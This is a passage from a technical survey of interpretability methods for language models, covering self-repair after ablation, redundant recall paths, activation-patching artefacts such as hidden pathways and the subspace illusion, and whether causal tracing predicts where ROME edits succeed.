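*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for backup heads by removing the name movers and measuring how much the effect of every other head grows. When heads are ranked by this growth, a known backup head has a 0.94 chance of ranking above another head. When they are ranked by the effect of removing them from the intact model, the chance is 0.60, only slightly better than guessing. These results concern the order of the heads and not the size of their effects, so they don't conflict with the tiny changes that Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured for some of these heads.

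A search for a backup circuit can also find none. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuit it had found for distinguishing living from non-living things, then repeated its search on the rest of each model. It found no compact replacement in any of the four models. The search used gradient-based estimates, which can miss components, so the result makes a strong backup less likely but doesn't rule one out.

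### Does repair switch on?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that some components always oppose an earlier signal in proportion to its strength, so removing the signal also removes the opposition. On this account, later layers do not respond to damage, although the word "repair" suggests that they do.

They asked four instruction-tuned models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues moved these neurons gradually from their clean values (λ = 1) to their values on a matching statement with the opposite verdict (λ = −1). They then measured what later neurons and other small components contributed:

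```
contribution = own + γ · λ
```

Here "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the signal, and γ is the slope. Lines that the researchers fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ well, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91. This is evidence against components starting to compensate only after serious damage, since their contributions would then stay flat at first and rise later. Of 81 components, 52 had reliably negative slopes, so they contributed more as the signal weakened. Another 16 had positive slopes.

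The linear rule is compatible with the Hydra effect. If "own" is large enough, a component with a negative slope contributes positively in the clean run and even more after an ablation, as attention in layer 20 did in Chinchilla. But Ahmad and colleagues tested one task at one token position, and the response levels off beyond λ = −1. They also chose components whose weights are associated with words for truth and falsity, so the ratio of negative to positive slopes may not hold for the whole model.

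If they are right, the amount of repair depends on the replacement value. Replacing an activation with zero can change the signal by more or less than replacing it with a value from another prompt, so two noising profiles of the same model may show different amounts of repair.

Layers also oppose each other without any intervention. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream in seven model families. In five of them, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer's vector tended to point partly opposite to the previous layer's. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated directions and −1 means exactly opposite ones. The pattern didn't extend to layers further apart.

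When Patrawala and colleagues scaled up one layer's output, the next layer's opposing output grew roughly in proportion. When they removed the layer's output, the next layer sometimes wrote in the same direction as the missing vector. Further tests suggested that the next layer cancels some directions almost completely and reinforces others. A layer may therefore write a large vector, only part of which lasts beyond the next layer. GPT-2 and the Phi models don't show this pattern, so the amount of repair in GPT-2 is a poor guide to what a profile of a newer model might miss.

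### Repair in small and large models

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) compared repair in Pythia models of different sizes trained on the same data. In the indirect object task, they removed the heads that retrieve the right name until the direct contribution to the logit difference had fallen by 0.5. The logit difference ended up about 0.05 higher than before in the model with 410 million parameters, but fell by about 0.38 in the model with 12 billion. In a noising experiment, similar damage would therefore appear harmless in the small model and serious in the large one.

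In another experiment, they removed somewhat more and held later heads at their clean outputs, so that these heads couldn't compensate:

| Model | Direct contribution removed | Loss with normal responses | Loss with backup and suppression heads held at clean outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

In the smallest model, the intervention appears to improve the answer slightly. When the researchers freeze the later heads, the same intervention causes a loss close to the full contribution it removes. In the larger models, the loss with those heads frozen is greater than the contribution removed, so it includes more than the direct effect that repair had hidden. Freezing the heads also changes what the blocks after them compute.

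Much of the difference between the models comes from suppression. The suppressing heads subtract about 1.1 logits in the smallest model's clean run but 0.2 in the largest, so the largest model has less suppression to release. These results come from one task with templated prompts, and they don't show that large models repair less in general.

### Locking and isolating layers

In the experiments above, researchers remove a component and observe how the others respond. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) instead look for a small set of layers that is enough to recall a fact. They use prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" and intervene at the entity's tokens, here "Angela Merkel".

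In their first operation, Hochman and colleagues lock the entity's representation by copying its activations after some layer into all higher layers at the same tokens, so later layers can't change them. The other tokens run normally and can still read the locked representation through attention. The researchers consider the attribute available at the earliest layer after which they can lock the representation and the model still answers "German".

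In the six-layer example from earlier sections, locking gives different results for the two versions of the model:

| Lock after | Embedding | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 2 looks up the fact at the subject | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Layer 5 looks up the fact at the last token | Right | Right | Right | Right | Right |

Residual-stream patching gives the same curves for both versions, so locking adds information. The second row also shows that "available" is ambiguous, because the entity's representation may contain the answer or only the identity that another token needs to look up the answer.

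The other operation isolates a subset of layers. It needs a second prompt about a different entity, with the same type of name, the same number of tokens and a different answer, such as "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is". To isolate layers 4 and 8, the researcher does the following at the entity's tokens:

1. Give layer 4 the embedding of "Angela Merkel" directly.
2. Give layer 8 the output of layer 4.
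3. Give every other layer before layer 8 the activations from the Bill Gates prompt.

If the model still answers "German", it didn't need the skipped layers to process Angela Merkel, since anything that later tokens read from those layers would have been about Bill Gates.

Hochman and colleagues search for a path by starting at the embedding and making the longest jump that preserves the answer. They repeat this from each layer they reach until locking the latest layer is enough. The main search can't go beyond the depth they found with the locking test. To look for an alternative path, they repeat the search and let it use every layer.

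### Several paths to the same fact

Hochman and colleagues ran the search on 2,000 prompts for each of two models, using only prompts that the model answered correctly:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Mean depth at which the attribute is available | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Mean length of the main path | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Main paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
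| Prompts with a different, alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Mean length of the alternative path | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Mean depth at which the alternative path ends | 13.93 | 18.06 |

The path lengths count the embedding as a step, so the main path contains about 4.9 layers in Llama and 7.0 in Qwen. Llama's main paths leave out only 0.7 layers on average, and two thirds of them leave out none. The evidence that recall skips layers is therefore much stronger for Qwen, but in both models, recalling most facts requires several layers in sequence.

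For about a third of the prompts, the model also answered correctly when Hochman and colleagues joined the beginning of the main path to the end of the alternative path. The two paths are therefore not always separate mechanisms that work only as a whole.

The final representation on a path often isn't enough by itself. When the researchers kept only that representation from the main path and used the other entity's activations in all earlier layers, Llama failed on 44.5% of prompts and Qwen on 56.1%. A further test suggests that the models also need information passed to later tokens before the path is complete. At least one layer on the path had to pass such information in 50.1% of Llama's main paths and 63.8% of Qwen's. For these facts, no single layer's representation of the entity contains everything that the rest of the model uses.

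### A single peak with several paths

A peak may mark only one of several necessary steps. If several sets of layers can each perform the computation, the peak may fall on a layer that isn't involved.

Suppose the model answers correctly if layers 2 and 4 both have their clean outputs, or if layers 7 and 9 both do, and none of these layers depends on another's output. Corrupting one layer leaves the other pair intact, and restoring one layer completes neither pair, so both curves and the interaction are zero, as in the earlier majority vote example. If the researcher restores three adjacent layers at a time, the curve spikes at layers 3 and 8 because they are the middle layers of the groups that contain a full pair, although they have no effect themselves.

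The results from Llama and Qwen make such cases plausible, but they don't show how often ordinary profiles contain them. Isolating layers gives a deep layer an early representation it would not normally receive. An ordinary noising experiment leaves most of the residual stream unchanged, and the deeper layers may respond differently.

Hochman and colleagues also point out that their search is greedy. It takes the longest jump available at each step and doesn't test every combination, so it can miss valid paths. They searched with only two upper limits on depth, and they regard the amount of redundancy they found as a lower bound. They count a path as successful if the model's top answer stays correct, so a skipped layer may still normally raise that answer's logit.

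It is unclear whether the alternative paths operate in clean runs. The deeper layers might compute facts about the entity in those runs too, or this ability might be a remnant of training that the model doesn't normally use. An alternative path is therefore evidence that the layers can compute these facts, but only indirect evidence that they do so in clean runs.

The depth of the alternative path also depends on what the researcher puts into the skipped layers. In a variant without a second entity, Hochman and colleagues gave these layers an earlier representation of the original entity instead. The main paths barely changed, and the alternative paths kept roughly the same length but ended deeper:

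| Values in the skipped layers | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| A different entity | 13.93 | 18.06 |
| The same entity, from an earlier step | 17.73 | 20.87 |

Conflicting information about another entity may force the model to compute the attribute sooner to override it. Without that conflict, the search can place the computation later. The number of layers on an alternative path is therefore a more stable finding than their location.

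## Effects created by the intervention itself

A per-layer profile can depend on the details of the intervention, as the depth of the alternative paths in Llama and Qwen does. Sometimes the code inserts the wrong activation. Even when it inserts the right one, later layers sometimes respond to the mixture of clean and corrupted activations in a way they wouldn't on an ordinary prompt.

### Recovery near 1 and near 0

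*How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* compares runs on the same question followed by a right or a wrong answer, such as "911" or "999" for an ambulance in the US. In its patching experiment, it inserts the residual stream from the right-answer run into the wrong-answer run, one layer at a time, and measures how far the logit of the right answer recovers. These are means and standard deviations across questions:

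| Model | Middle layers | Late layers | Control questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 13B | −0.01 ± 0.97 | −0.05 ± 0.95 | −0.03 ± 1.07 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.21 ± 0.97 | 0.16 ± 0.96 | 0.07 ± 1.00 |
| StableLM-2 1.6B | 1.13 ± 0.80 | 1.01 ± 0.89 | 1.38 ± 0.74 |

In the control questions, the obvious answer is also the right one. The paper traces the StableLM-2 values to a mismatch between the numbering of the stored activations and the numbering of the layers. StableLM-2 stores its layers under a different name from the other models, so the code inserted a nearly final state at every depth. Such a state already contains the answer, so high recovery is not evidence about the layer that receives it, and it was right to exclude the result.

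However, its two general reasons for doing so are too strict. Replacing the full state recovers the answer at every layer, including the first, where the paper argues that a patch can't. Recovery can also legitimately exceed 1, although the paper argues otherwise. Suppose some heads add 8 to the logit difference in the clean run and others subtract 2, giving 6, and the corrupted run gives −6 with the subtracting heads inactive. Restoring only the first group gives 8, a recovery of 14/12, or 1.17. A value above 1 is a reason to check the code, but doesn't prove that the code is wrong.

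The near-zero curve for LLaMA-2 is also suspect. As the paper describes the experiment, the two runs differ only in their last token. Earlier positions can't attend to that token, so their activations are identical in both runs at every layer. Recovery must therefore be 1 if the patch includes the last position, because that reproduces the entire right-answer run, and 0 if it doesn't, because the patch then changes nothing. In either case, recovery can vary between questions only through rounding errors, yet the standard deviations are close to 1 in all three models.

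The code may have another fault, or the answers may have been longer than one token, since the paper's appendix prints whole sentences as examples. In either case, the LLaMA-2 curve is weak support for the paper's conclusion that patching finds no decisive layer. The mean effect of −0.01 also has a standard deviation of 0.97, which means the patch had large effects in both directions that canceled on average.

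In Mistral, the mean effect was 0.32 ± 0.96 on the 182 questions that require a specialist fact. If each question contributes one value, the standard error is about 0.07, so the average effect is probably not zero. But the effect varies widely between questions and isn't concentrated in any band of layers. Even if the code is correct, the result supports only a modest average benefit from the patch on these questions.

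The paper also reports that its patching code and the software library's code for recording activations interfered with each other on the same layer. This sometimes returned invalid numbers, with no error message. A mismatch of a single layer would be even harder to notice, because it could shift the curve and still leave it plausible.

### Clean activations in a corrupted context

When the code works, the inserted activation is one that the model produced on a real prompt. The state that results from the patch may still be new. After a patch at the subject, for example, that position may encode the Eiffel Tower while later positions have already received information about the Colosseum. How unusual the state is depends on what the patch replaces:

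| Patch | Could the new stream vector come from an ordinary run? | Could the state of all positions? |
|---|---|---|
| Output of one block | Usually not, because it adds a clean output to a corrupted stream | Usually not |
| Residual stream at one position | Yes | Usually not |
| Residual stream at every position | Yes | Yes |

*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that mixing parts of two activations can easily produce an activation outside the normal range. Suppose a model's activations fill a disc of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre. Among convex shapes, only a box aligned with the axes avoids this, because each number in it can vary independently of the others. The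 same reasoning applies to vectors at different token positions, because attention makes them depend on one another.

To measure divergence in real models, Grant and colleagues used the Earth Mover's Distance, the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to match another set. If the natural values are 0 and 2 and the patched values are 1 and 5, the best matching moves 0 to 1 and 2 to 5, an average distance of 2. As a baseline, they computed the distance between two sets of natural activations.

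Grant and colleagues tested three kinds of intervention on models from the Llama family. The first adds the average difference between two conditions to an activation. The second replaces an activation with its reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that describes activations as combinations of a few features. The third, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns which directions in activation space carry a chosen variable and swaps only the values along them. All three produced activations further from the natural ones than the baseline. Grant and colleagues stress that this doesn't make the methods or their findings invalid.

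None of these interventions replaces a whole layer. A whole residual vector from another run would not register as unusual on the measure, because the model produced it naturally. To detect the divergence, a researcher would have to compare several positions jointly or look at the layers after the patch.

### Harmless and harmful divergence

A divergence is harmless if it has no effect on later computation. If the next step multiplies the activation h by a matrix W, adding a vector v with Wv = 0 doesn't change the result, since W(h + v) = Wh. Similarly, if later layers use only the sign of a number, a patch can pair that number with other values in a combination that never occurs naturally, and the output stays the same as long as the sign does.

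Whether a divergence is harmless also depends on what the researcher claims. A divergence may change the activations at an intermediate layer but leave the final output unchanged because a later layer cancels the change. This is harmless to a claim about the output but could mislead a researcher who studies the intermediate layer.

The harmful cases involve what Grant and colleagues call hidden pathways, parts of a network that are inactive on natural inputs but affect the output after an intervention. Their example has four input numbers and three units, each of which outputs zero if its input is negative:

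```
unit 1 = max(0, 0.75·h1 + 0.25·h2 + 0.5·h4 − 0.5)
unit 2 = max(0, h2 − 0.5)
unit 3 = max(0, h1 + h2 − h3 − h4)
```

The network answers A if the units sum to more than zero. Natural A activations are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and natural B activations are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Adding the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the B activations changes both answers to A:

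| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B after the shift | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B after the shift | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The first B activation changes class only through unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input. A researcher who looked only at the answer would think the intervention had used the network's normal way of recognising A.

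The consequences may also appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues add a third answer, C, whose score is unit 3 plus a context value minus 1. With the patched activation, the network still answers A when the context value is 0.5, but answers C when it is 1. If unit 3 were inactive, C would score no more than 0 in either context, and the network would not choose it. A patch that looks safe on one set of prompts can therefore fail on another, and nobody can test all contexts.

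Replacing the whole B vector with an A vector would not activate unit 3 here. But a whole-vector patch can have the same problem when other positions stay corrupted. Suppose a is 1 if the subject position holds the clean name, b is 1 if a later position has received the corrupted name, and a unit computes max(0, a + b − 1):

| Run | a | b | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 1 | 0 |
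| Clean subject in the corrupted run | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted subject in the clean run | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a unit is inactive in both ordinary runs but becomes active after the denoising patch. If it raises the logit of the right answer by 1, it adds 1 to the denoising effect and nothing to the noising effect, so it contributes −1 to the interaction. Redundant layers also produce a negative interaction. A researcher can distinguish the two cases by checking which units are active only after the patch. Grant and colleagues also suggest this kind of audit.

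### Keeping patched activations close to natural ones

As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues change how DAS learns its directions. For each swap, they collect natural activations that already have the combination of values the swap should produce, and average them. They then add a penalty that grows as the patched activation ĥ moves away from this average, h̄:

```
penalty = ½ · ‖ĥ − h̄‖² − ½ · cosine similarity(ĥ, h̄)
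```

With a small weight on this penalty, DAS matched its earlier accuracy on a Llama-based model with 7 billion parameters, and the patched activations were closer to the natural ones. In an artificial task with ten classes, training on a version of the penalty alone reduced the distance between patched and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy stayed above 99%. This training also gave higher accuracy on classes that weren't used to learn the directions. Across 30 training runs, distance from the natural activations explained 73% of the variance in accuracy on these new classes.

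An average of natural activations isn't always natural. In the example with three units, the average A activation is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), for which all three units are zero, so the network doesn't classify it as A. Grant and colleagues say that reducing divergence doesn't guarantee that there are no hidden pathways, and that their penalty doesn't specifically target harmful divergence. The penalty is also of little use for patching whole layers, because such a patch has no learned direction to adjust. The nearest equivalent is to choose a corrupted prompt closer to the clean one.

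### The subspace illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a hidden pathway that arises when a patch changes an activation along only one direction. Their smallest example takes a number x, computes three hidden values, and returns x:

```
h = (x, 0, x)
y = 0·h1 + 2·h2 + 1·h3 = x
```

The value h1 varies with the input but can't affect the output. They call it disconnected. The value h2 could affect the output but is always 0, so they call it dormant. Only h3 carries the signal. Now take a run with x = 1 and patch in values from a run with x = 5. A patch along the diagonal between h1 and h2 replaces the activation's component in that direction and leaves everything perpendicular to it alone:

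| Patch | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| h1 and h2 in full | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Diagonal between h1 and h2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The diagonal patch produces exactly the output expected from changing x, although h3 still holds the old value. h1 differs by 4 between the runs, and the patch divides this difference equally between h1 and h2. This gives h2 a value of 2, which it never has in an ordinary run. Patching h1 and h2 in full has no effect, because h2 is 0 in both runs.

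Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. They used pairs of indirect object prompts in which "Mary and John" becomes "John and Mary" but John remains the repeated name. The S-inhibition heads' signal to the name movers depends on the position of the repeated name, so transferring it between the prompts should make the model answer "John". The researchers used DAS to find one direction in the hidden activations of the layer 8 MLP and one in the residual stream after layer 8, both at the last token. The table shows how far each patch reduced the logit difference in favour of "Mary", where more than 100% means that the model on average prefers "John":

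| Patch | Layer 8 MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Disconnected part alone | 0% | 13.9% |

Patching the direction in the MLP has a large effect, while patching the whole activation slightly helps the model give the right answer. Removing the direction's disconnected part also eliminates most of the effect, though that part should not matter if the model uses this direction. An MLP in GPT-2 small can have many such directions because its output matrix maps 3,072 dimensions to 768, leaving at least 2,304 with no effect on the output. In the residual stream, Makelov and colleagues treated the part that the name movers' queries ignore as disconnected, and removing it made little difference.

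"Mary" is the correct answer to both prompts, but even the successful residual-stream patch leads to an answer that neither prompt produces. This doesn't make the result an artefact, because the name movers follow a signal that they also use in ordinary runs, which in this prompt points to the other name. An unusual output alone therefore doesn't show that a patch has used an unusual mechanism.

### A reply from the developers of DAS

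Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". In their view, these directions reflect how a network represents information, and activations will naturally vary in directions that later weights ignore. They add that ordinary activation patching produces the same situations.

They also argue that the test with the disconnected part rejects directions that the model really uses. In the small network, the direction of h3 splits into a part that can't affect the output and a remainder:

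```
(0, 0, 1) = (0, −0.4, 0.8) + (0, 0.4, 0.2)
```

Patching from 5 into 1 along h3 gives 5, but patching only the remainder gives 1.8, an increase of 0.8, which is a fifth of the full change. This test would therefore classify the one direction that carries the signal as an illusion.

This calculation uses the remainder at its reduced length, however, whereas Makelov and colleagues define patching for directions of length 1. With d = (4, 0, 4) for the difference between the runs, w = (0, 2, 1) for the output weights and r for the remainder, the rescaled patch changes the output by:

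```
(d·r)(w·r) / (r·r) = 0.8 × 1 / 0.2 = 4
```

The output is then 5, so h3 passes the test. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make h3 look even worse, but in this example it doesn't. The diagonal also passes, because the output depends on a single combination of the hidden values, and the remainder of any direction points along that combination. We therefore can't tell from this small network whether the test works. The evidence from GPT-2, where the MLP's output has 768 dimensions, matters more.

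Wu and colleagues also find that evidence weak. The direction in the MLP changed the model's answer on at most 4.2% of prompts, compared with success rates of around 85% in their own work on another task. They regard this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues address this kind of objection in their paper, arguing that several components normally share the signal, so one that consistently removes almost half the logit difference is important even if it rarely changes the answer alone.

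The disagreement is partly about the purpose of the experiment. A dormant pathway is useful to find if the aim is to learn what a network could do. But a per-layer profile is usually meant to explain an ordinary run, and a pathway that only the patch activates is misleading for that purpose.

Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the MLP might instead contain two meaningful signals that normally cancel. They consider this less likely, partly because they found an even stronger direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. They also expect such directions in most MLPs that lie between two communicating components, and it would be surprising if all those MLPs took part in the task.

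### How far this affects patches of whole layers

The subspace illusion requires patching only part of an activation. Patching the whole MLP moves the disconnected and dormant parts together, so the dormant part keeps a value it has in an ordinary run. In GPT-2, this patch accordingly had almost no effect. Patching the residual stream at a single position is safer still, because no earlier component can send information past the patch at that position, so Makelov and colleagues recommend it for methods such as DAS.

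A whole layer is still only part of the model, however, and patching it can separate it from another layer whose effect it normally cancels. An example from Grant and colleagues shows how. They use four numbers within one activation, but the arithmetic is the same if h1 to h4 come from four layers:

```
y = h1 − h2 + ½·h3 + ½·h4
clean run:      h = (3, 3, −1, −1)   y = −1
corrupted run:  h = (1, 1, 1, 1)     y = 1
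```

| Restored in the corrupted run | Output | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | 3 | −1 |
| h2 | −1 | 1 |
| h1 and h2 | 1 | 0 |
| h3 and h4 | −1 | 1 |

In ordinary runs h1 and h2 always cancel, and h3 and h4 determine the answer. A profile would nevertheless show full recovery at h2. Patching h1 and h2 together would reveal the problem, but comparing noising with denoising would not, because the network is linear and both tests give the same effect. Grant and colleagues consider exact cancellation unlikely in practice, but partial cancellation does occur between whole components, as with the negative name movers.

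The illusion that can arise from intervening on a single direction is mostly a problem for finer methods. The wider problem, that an intervention can create unusual combinations of activations, still affects replacements of a single block or a single position. Replacing all positions at once avoids these combinations, but it also guarantees a flat curve.

### Control patches

Some patches have a result that a researcher can work out in advance, which makes them useful tests of the code:

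| Patch | Expected result at every tested layer |
|---|---|
| A run's own activation, inserted at the same place | No change |
| The residual stream at every position, from the clean run | Recovery of 1 |
| A position before the first token that differs | No change |
| The position that the model reads its answer from, after the last layer | Recovery of 1 |

Patching a run into itself would have exposed the mismatch in StableLM-2, because inserting a run's nearly final state into an early layer would normally change the output. Code that never applies any patch would also pass this test, so the researcher needs at least one test with an expected recovery of 1. Each test should give its expected result on every prompt, apart from rounding errors, because an average can hide failures in opposite directions, as the scatter in the LLaMA-2 results illustrates.

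These tests can't detect hidden pathways, but activations from an unrelated prompt can help show how much of a layer's apparent recovery comes from disrupting the wrong answer rather than supplying the right one. Suppose the corrupted run has a logit difference of −6 and the clean run has 6. Restoring a layer from the clean run raises the difference to −3, a recovery of 0.25, while inserting the same layer from an unrelated prompt raises it to −4, a recovery of 0.17. Most of the apparent recovery then comes from disruption. The unrelated prompt should have the same length and form, since a very different activation could disrupt the model more than the clean one does.

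*How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* lists a similar control as missing from its own study. It proposes a third run in which an unrelated token of similar frequency follows the question. Without that run, the results don't show whether the model rejects a wrong answer or adapts to whatever token it receives.

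## Whether the profile tells where to edit a model

Researchers often use a per-layer profile to choose which weights to edit. If the effect peaks at layer 17, they infer that the weights of layer 17 store the fact, and then that an edit should change those weights. Each inference needs a premise that the profile doesn't supply:

| Inference | Premise it needs |
|---|---|
| The effect peaks at layer 17, so layer 17 produced the information | The layer didn't just pass the information on, and windows or averages didn't move the peak |
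| Layer 17 produced the information, so its weights store the fact | The layer retrieved the fact and didn't just prepare an input for another layer |
| The weights of layer 17 store the fact, so an edit should change them | Editing a fact where the model stores it works better than editing elsewhere |

The last premise can fail even if the others hold. In the six-layer model from earlier sections, the MLP in layer 2 looks up a fact at the subject, and attention in layer 4 copies it to the last token. Suppose the lookup adds 4 units of "Seattle" to the subject's vector. One could edit layer 2 to add 4 units of "Paris" instead, or leave it alone and edit layer 3:

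```
edit in layer 2:   4·Paris
edit in layer 3:   4·Seattle + (−4·Seattle + 4·Paris) = 4·Paris
```

Attention in layer 4 reads the same vector whether the edit is made in layer 3 or in the layer that does the lookup, even though the layer 3 MLP has zero effect in the profile. An edit to the subject's MLP output in layer 4 or 5 would fail, because attention has already read the subject by then. The range of layers where an edit works therefore depends on when later tokens read the subject, and the lookup can be anywhere in that range.

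### Rank-one editing

Meng and colleagues used their tracing results to pick a single MLP in the middle layers and edit it with a method they call ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). They treat the MLP's second matrix, W, as a memory that returns a value vector when multiplied by a key vector. The key k* for the Space Needle is the input to this matrix at the last subject token, averaged over several texts that end with the name. To find the new value v*, they search for the MLP output that makes the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing how the model continues "Space Needle is a". They then change the matrix:

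```
W_new = W + Λ (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ
Λ     = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀ k*)
```

C summarises how keys vary in Wikipedia text, and the formula changes the values for other keys as little as possible. For example, if C is the identity matrix and W has the rows (2, 1) and (0, 1), the key (1, 0) returns (2, 0). To make it return (0, 3), the formula changes the rows to (0, 1) and (3, 1). The key (0, 1) returns (1, 1) before and after the edit, but the key (1, 1), which overlaps with the edited one, now returns (1, 4) instead of (3, 1).

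"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" tests ROME on CounterFact, a dataset of false statements built for the purpose. After ROME edited GPT-2 XL, the new answer was more probable than the old one in 100.0% of cases, and in 96.4% of paraphrased prompts. For similar subjects that should keep the old answer, the old answer was more probable in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also made the new answer more probable in every case, but it lowered the figure for similar subjects to 40.4%.

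Meng and colleagues then repeated the edits at different layers and tokens. Edits worked best at the last subject token and generalised best at the 18th layer, close to the peak of the MLP tracing curve. The team took this as confirmation of both where and how the model stores facts.

The result is good evidence that a middle-layer MLP can hold a fact, but weaker evidence that the edited layer held the original one. The formula works regardless of what the matrix returned before, and the search for v* can end at any output that produces the new answer. Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well. They also compared averages over many facts, and two average curves can peak in the same region even if each fact's best layer to edit is unrelated to its tracing peak.

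### Tracing and editing the same 652 facts

Hase and colleagues made the comparison fact by fact. They took the 652 facts that they had traced in GPT-J, which come from CounterFact, and used ROME to edit each one at layer 6, the default for this model, and at eight other layers from 1 to 28. They measured success by the rewrite score:

```
rewrite score = (P_after(new answer) − P_before(new answer)) / (1 − P_before(new answer))
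```

An edit that raises the probability of the new answer from 1% to 90% scores 0.89/0.99, or 0.90.

The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. If edits worked best where the model stores a fact, the correlation at layer 6 should be positive, because facts with a large tracing effect there would be easier to edit there.

They also pooled the layers and measured how much of the variance in rewrite scores each predictor explained (R²):

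| Predictor | R² |
|---|---|
| Choice of layer | 0.947 |
| Tracing effect | 0.016 |
| Both | 0.948 |

If we know which layer someone edited, also knowing the fact's tracing effect at that layer barely helps us predict whether the edit worked.

### Four variants of the editing task

Tracing restores a true answer, whereas these edits insert a false one, so tracing effects and edit success may be unrelated only because the tasks differ. To test this, Hase and colleagues tried four variants of the original task, error injection. They used four editing methods, which were ROME, MEMIT (a related method that spreads the edit over five layers), fine-tuning one layer, and fine-tuning five layers. The table uses their example prompt, "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in". The last column gives the largest gain in R² among the four methods from adding the tracing effect to the choice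 of layer as a predictor.

| Task | Aim of the edit | Largest gain in R² |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Make the model answer "Sweden" | 0.002 |
| Tracing reversal | Produce the answer that the model gives when the subject is noisy | 0.015 |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less probable | 0.003 |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more probable | 0.011 |
| Fact forcing | Make "Spain" more probable despite noise on the subject | 0.032 |

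Tracing and editing were most clearly related in fact forcing, and only with fine-tuning. With ROME, the gain was 0.003. Hase and colleagues attribute the relationship to the noisy input, because fact amplification has the same aim without the noise and shows a weaker relationship. This makes sense, since both tracing and fact forcing must produce the right answer from a damaged subject. But fact forcing is also the variant with the least practical use, and even there, always editing an early to middle layer worked better than following the tracing results.

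### How much variance was left to explain

ROME's average rewrite score in GPT-J was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation among the other layers for tracing to explain. The R² of 0.947 for choice of layer must come mostly from the last layer. We can estimate its score from the typical prediction error of 0.073 that Hase and colleagues report for the regression on layer, if we assume eight equally represented layers, seven of which average 0.98:

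```
total variance            = 0.073² / (1 − 0.947) ≈ 0.10
variance between layers   = 0.947 × 0.10 ≈ 0.095
(1/8) · (7/8) · (0.98 − m)² ≈ 0.095, so m ≈ 0.05
```

The average score in the last layer, m, was therefore probably close to zero. Edits there fail largely because ROME changes the MLP's output at the last subject token, and no attention follows the final layer to carry that change to the end of the prompt. The 0.947 mostly reflects this one unsuitable layer, so it is little help in choosing among the others.

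A fairer test is how much of the variance within layers the tracing effect explains. We can calculate this by dividing the gain in R² by the share that the choice of layer leaves unexplained:

| Score and method | R², layer | R², both | Share of the remaining variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite, ROME | 0.947 | 0.948 | 2% |
| Rewrite, fine-tuning one layer | 0.756 | 0.758 | 1% |
| Rewrite, MEMIT | 0.677 | 0.678 | under 1% |
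| Paraphrase, ROME | 0.279 | 0.303 | 3% |
| Average of three scores, ROME | 0.620 | 0.629 | 2% |
| Rewrite in fact forcing, fine-tuning five layers | 0.634 | 0.666 | 9% |

The paraphrase score, which measures whether an edit carries over to other wordings, is the best evidence against the objection. The choice of layer leaves 72% of the variance in this score unexplained, yet adding the tracing effect explains very little more. The average score, which combines rewriting, paraphrases and the effect on similar subjects, had a slightly negative relationship with the tracing effect at most layers, so even the small gain in R² is no reason to edit at the layer where that effect peaks.

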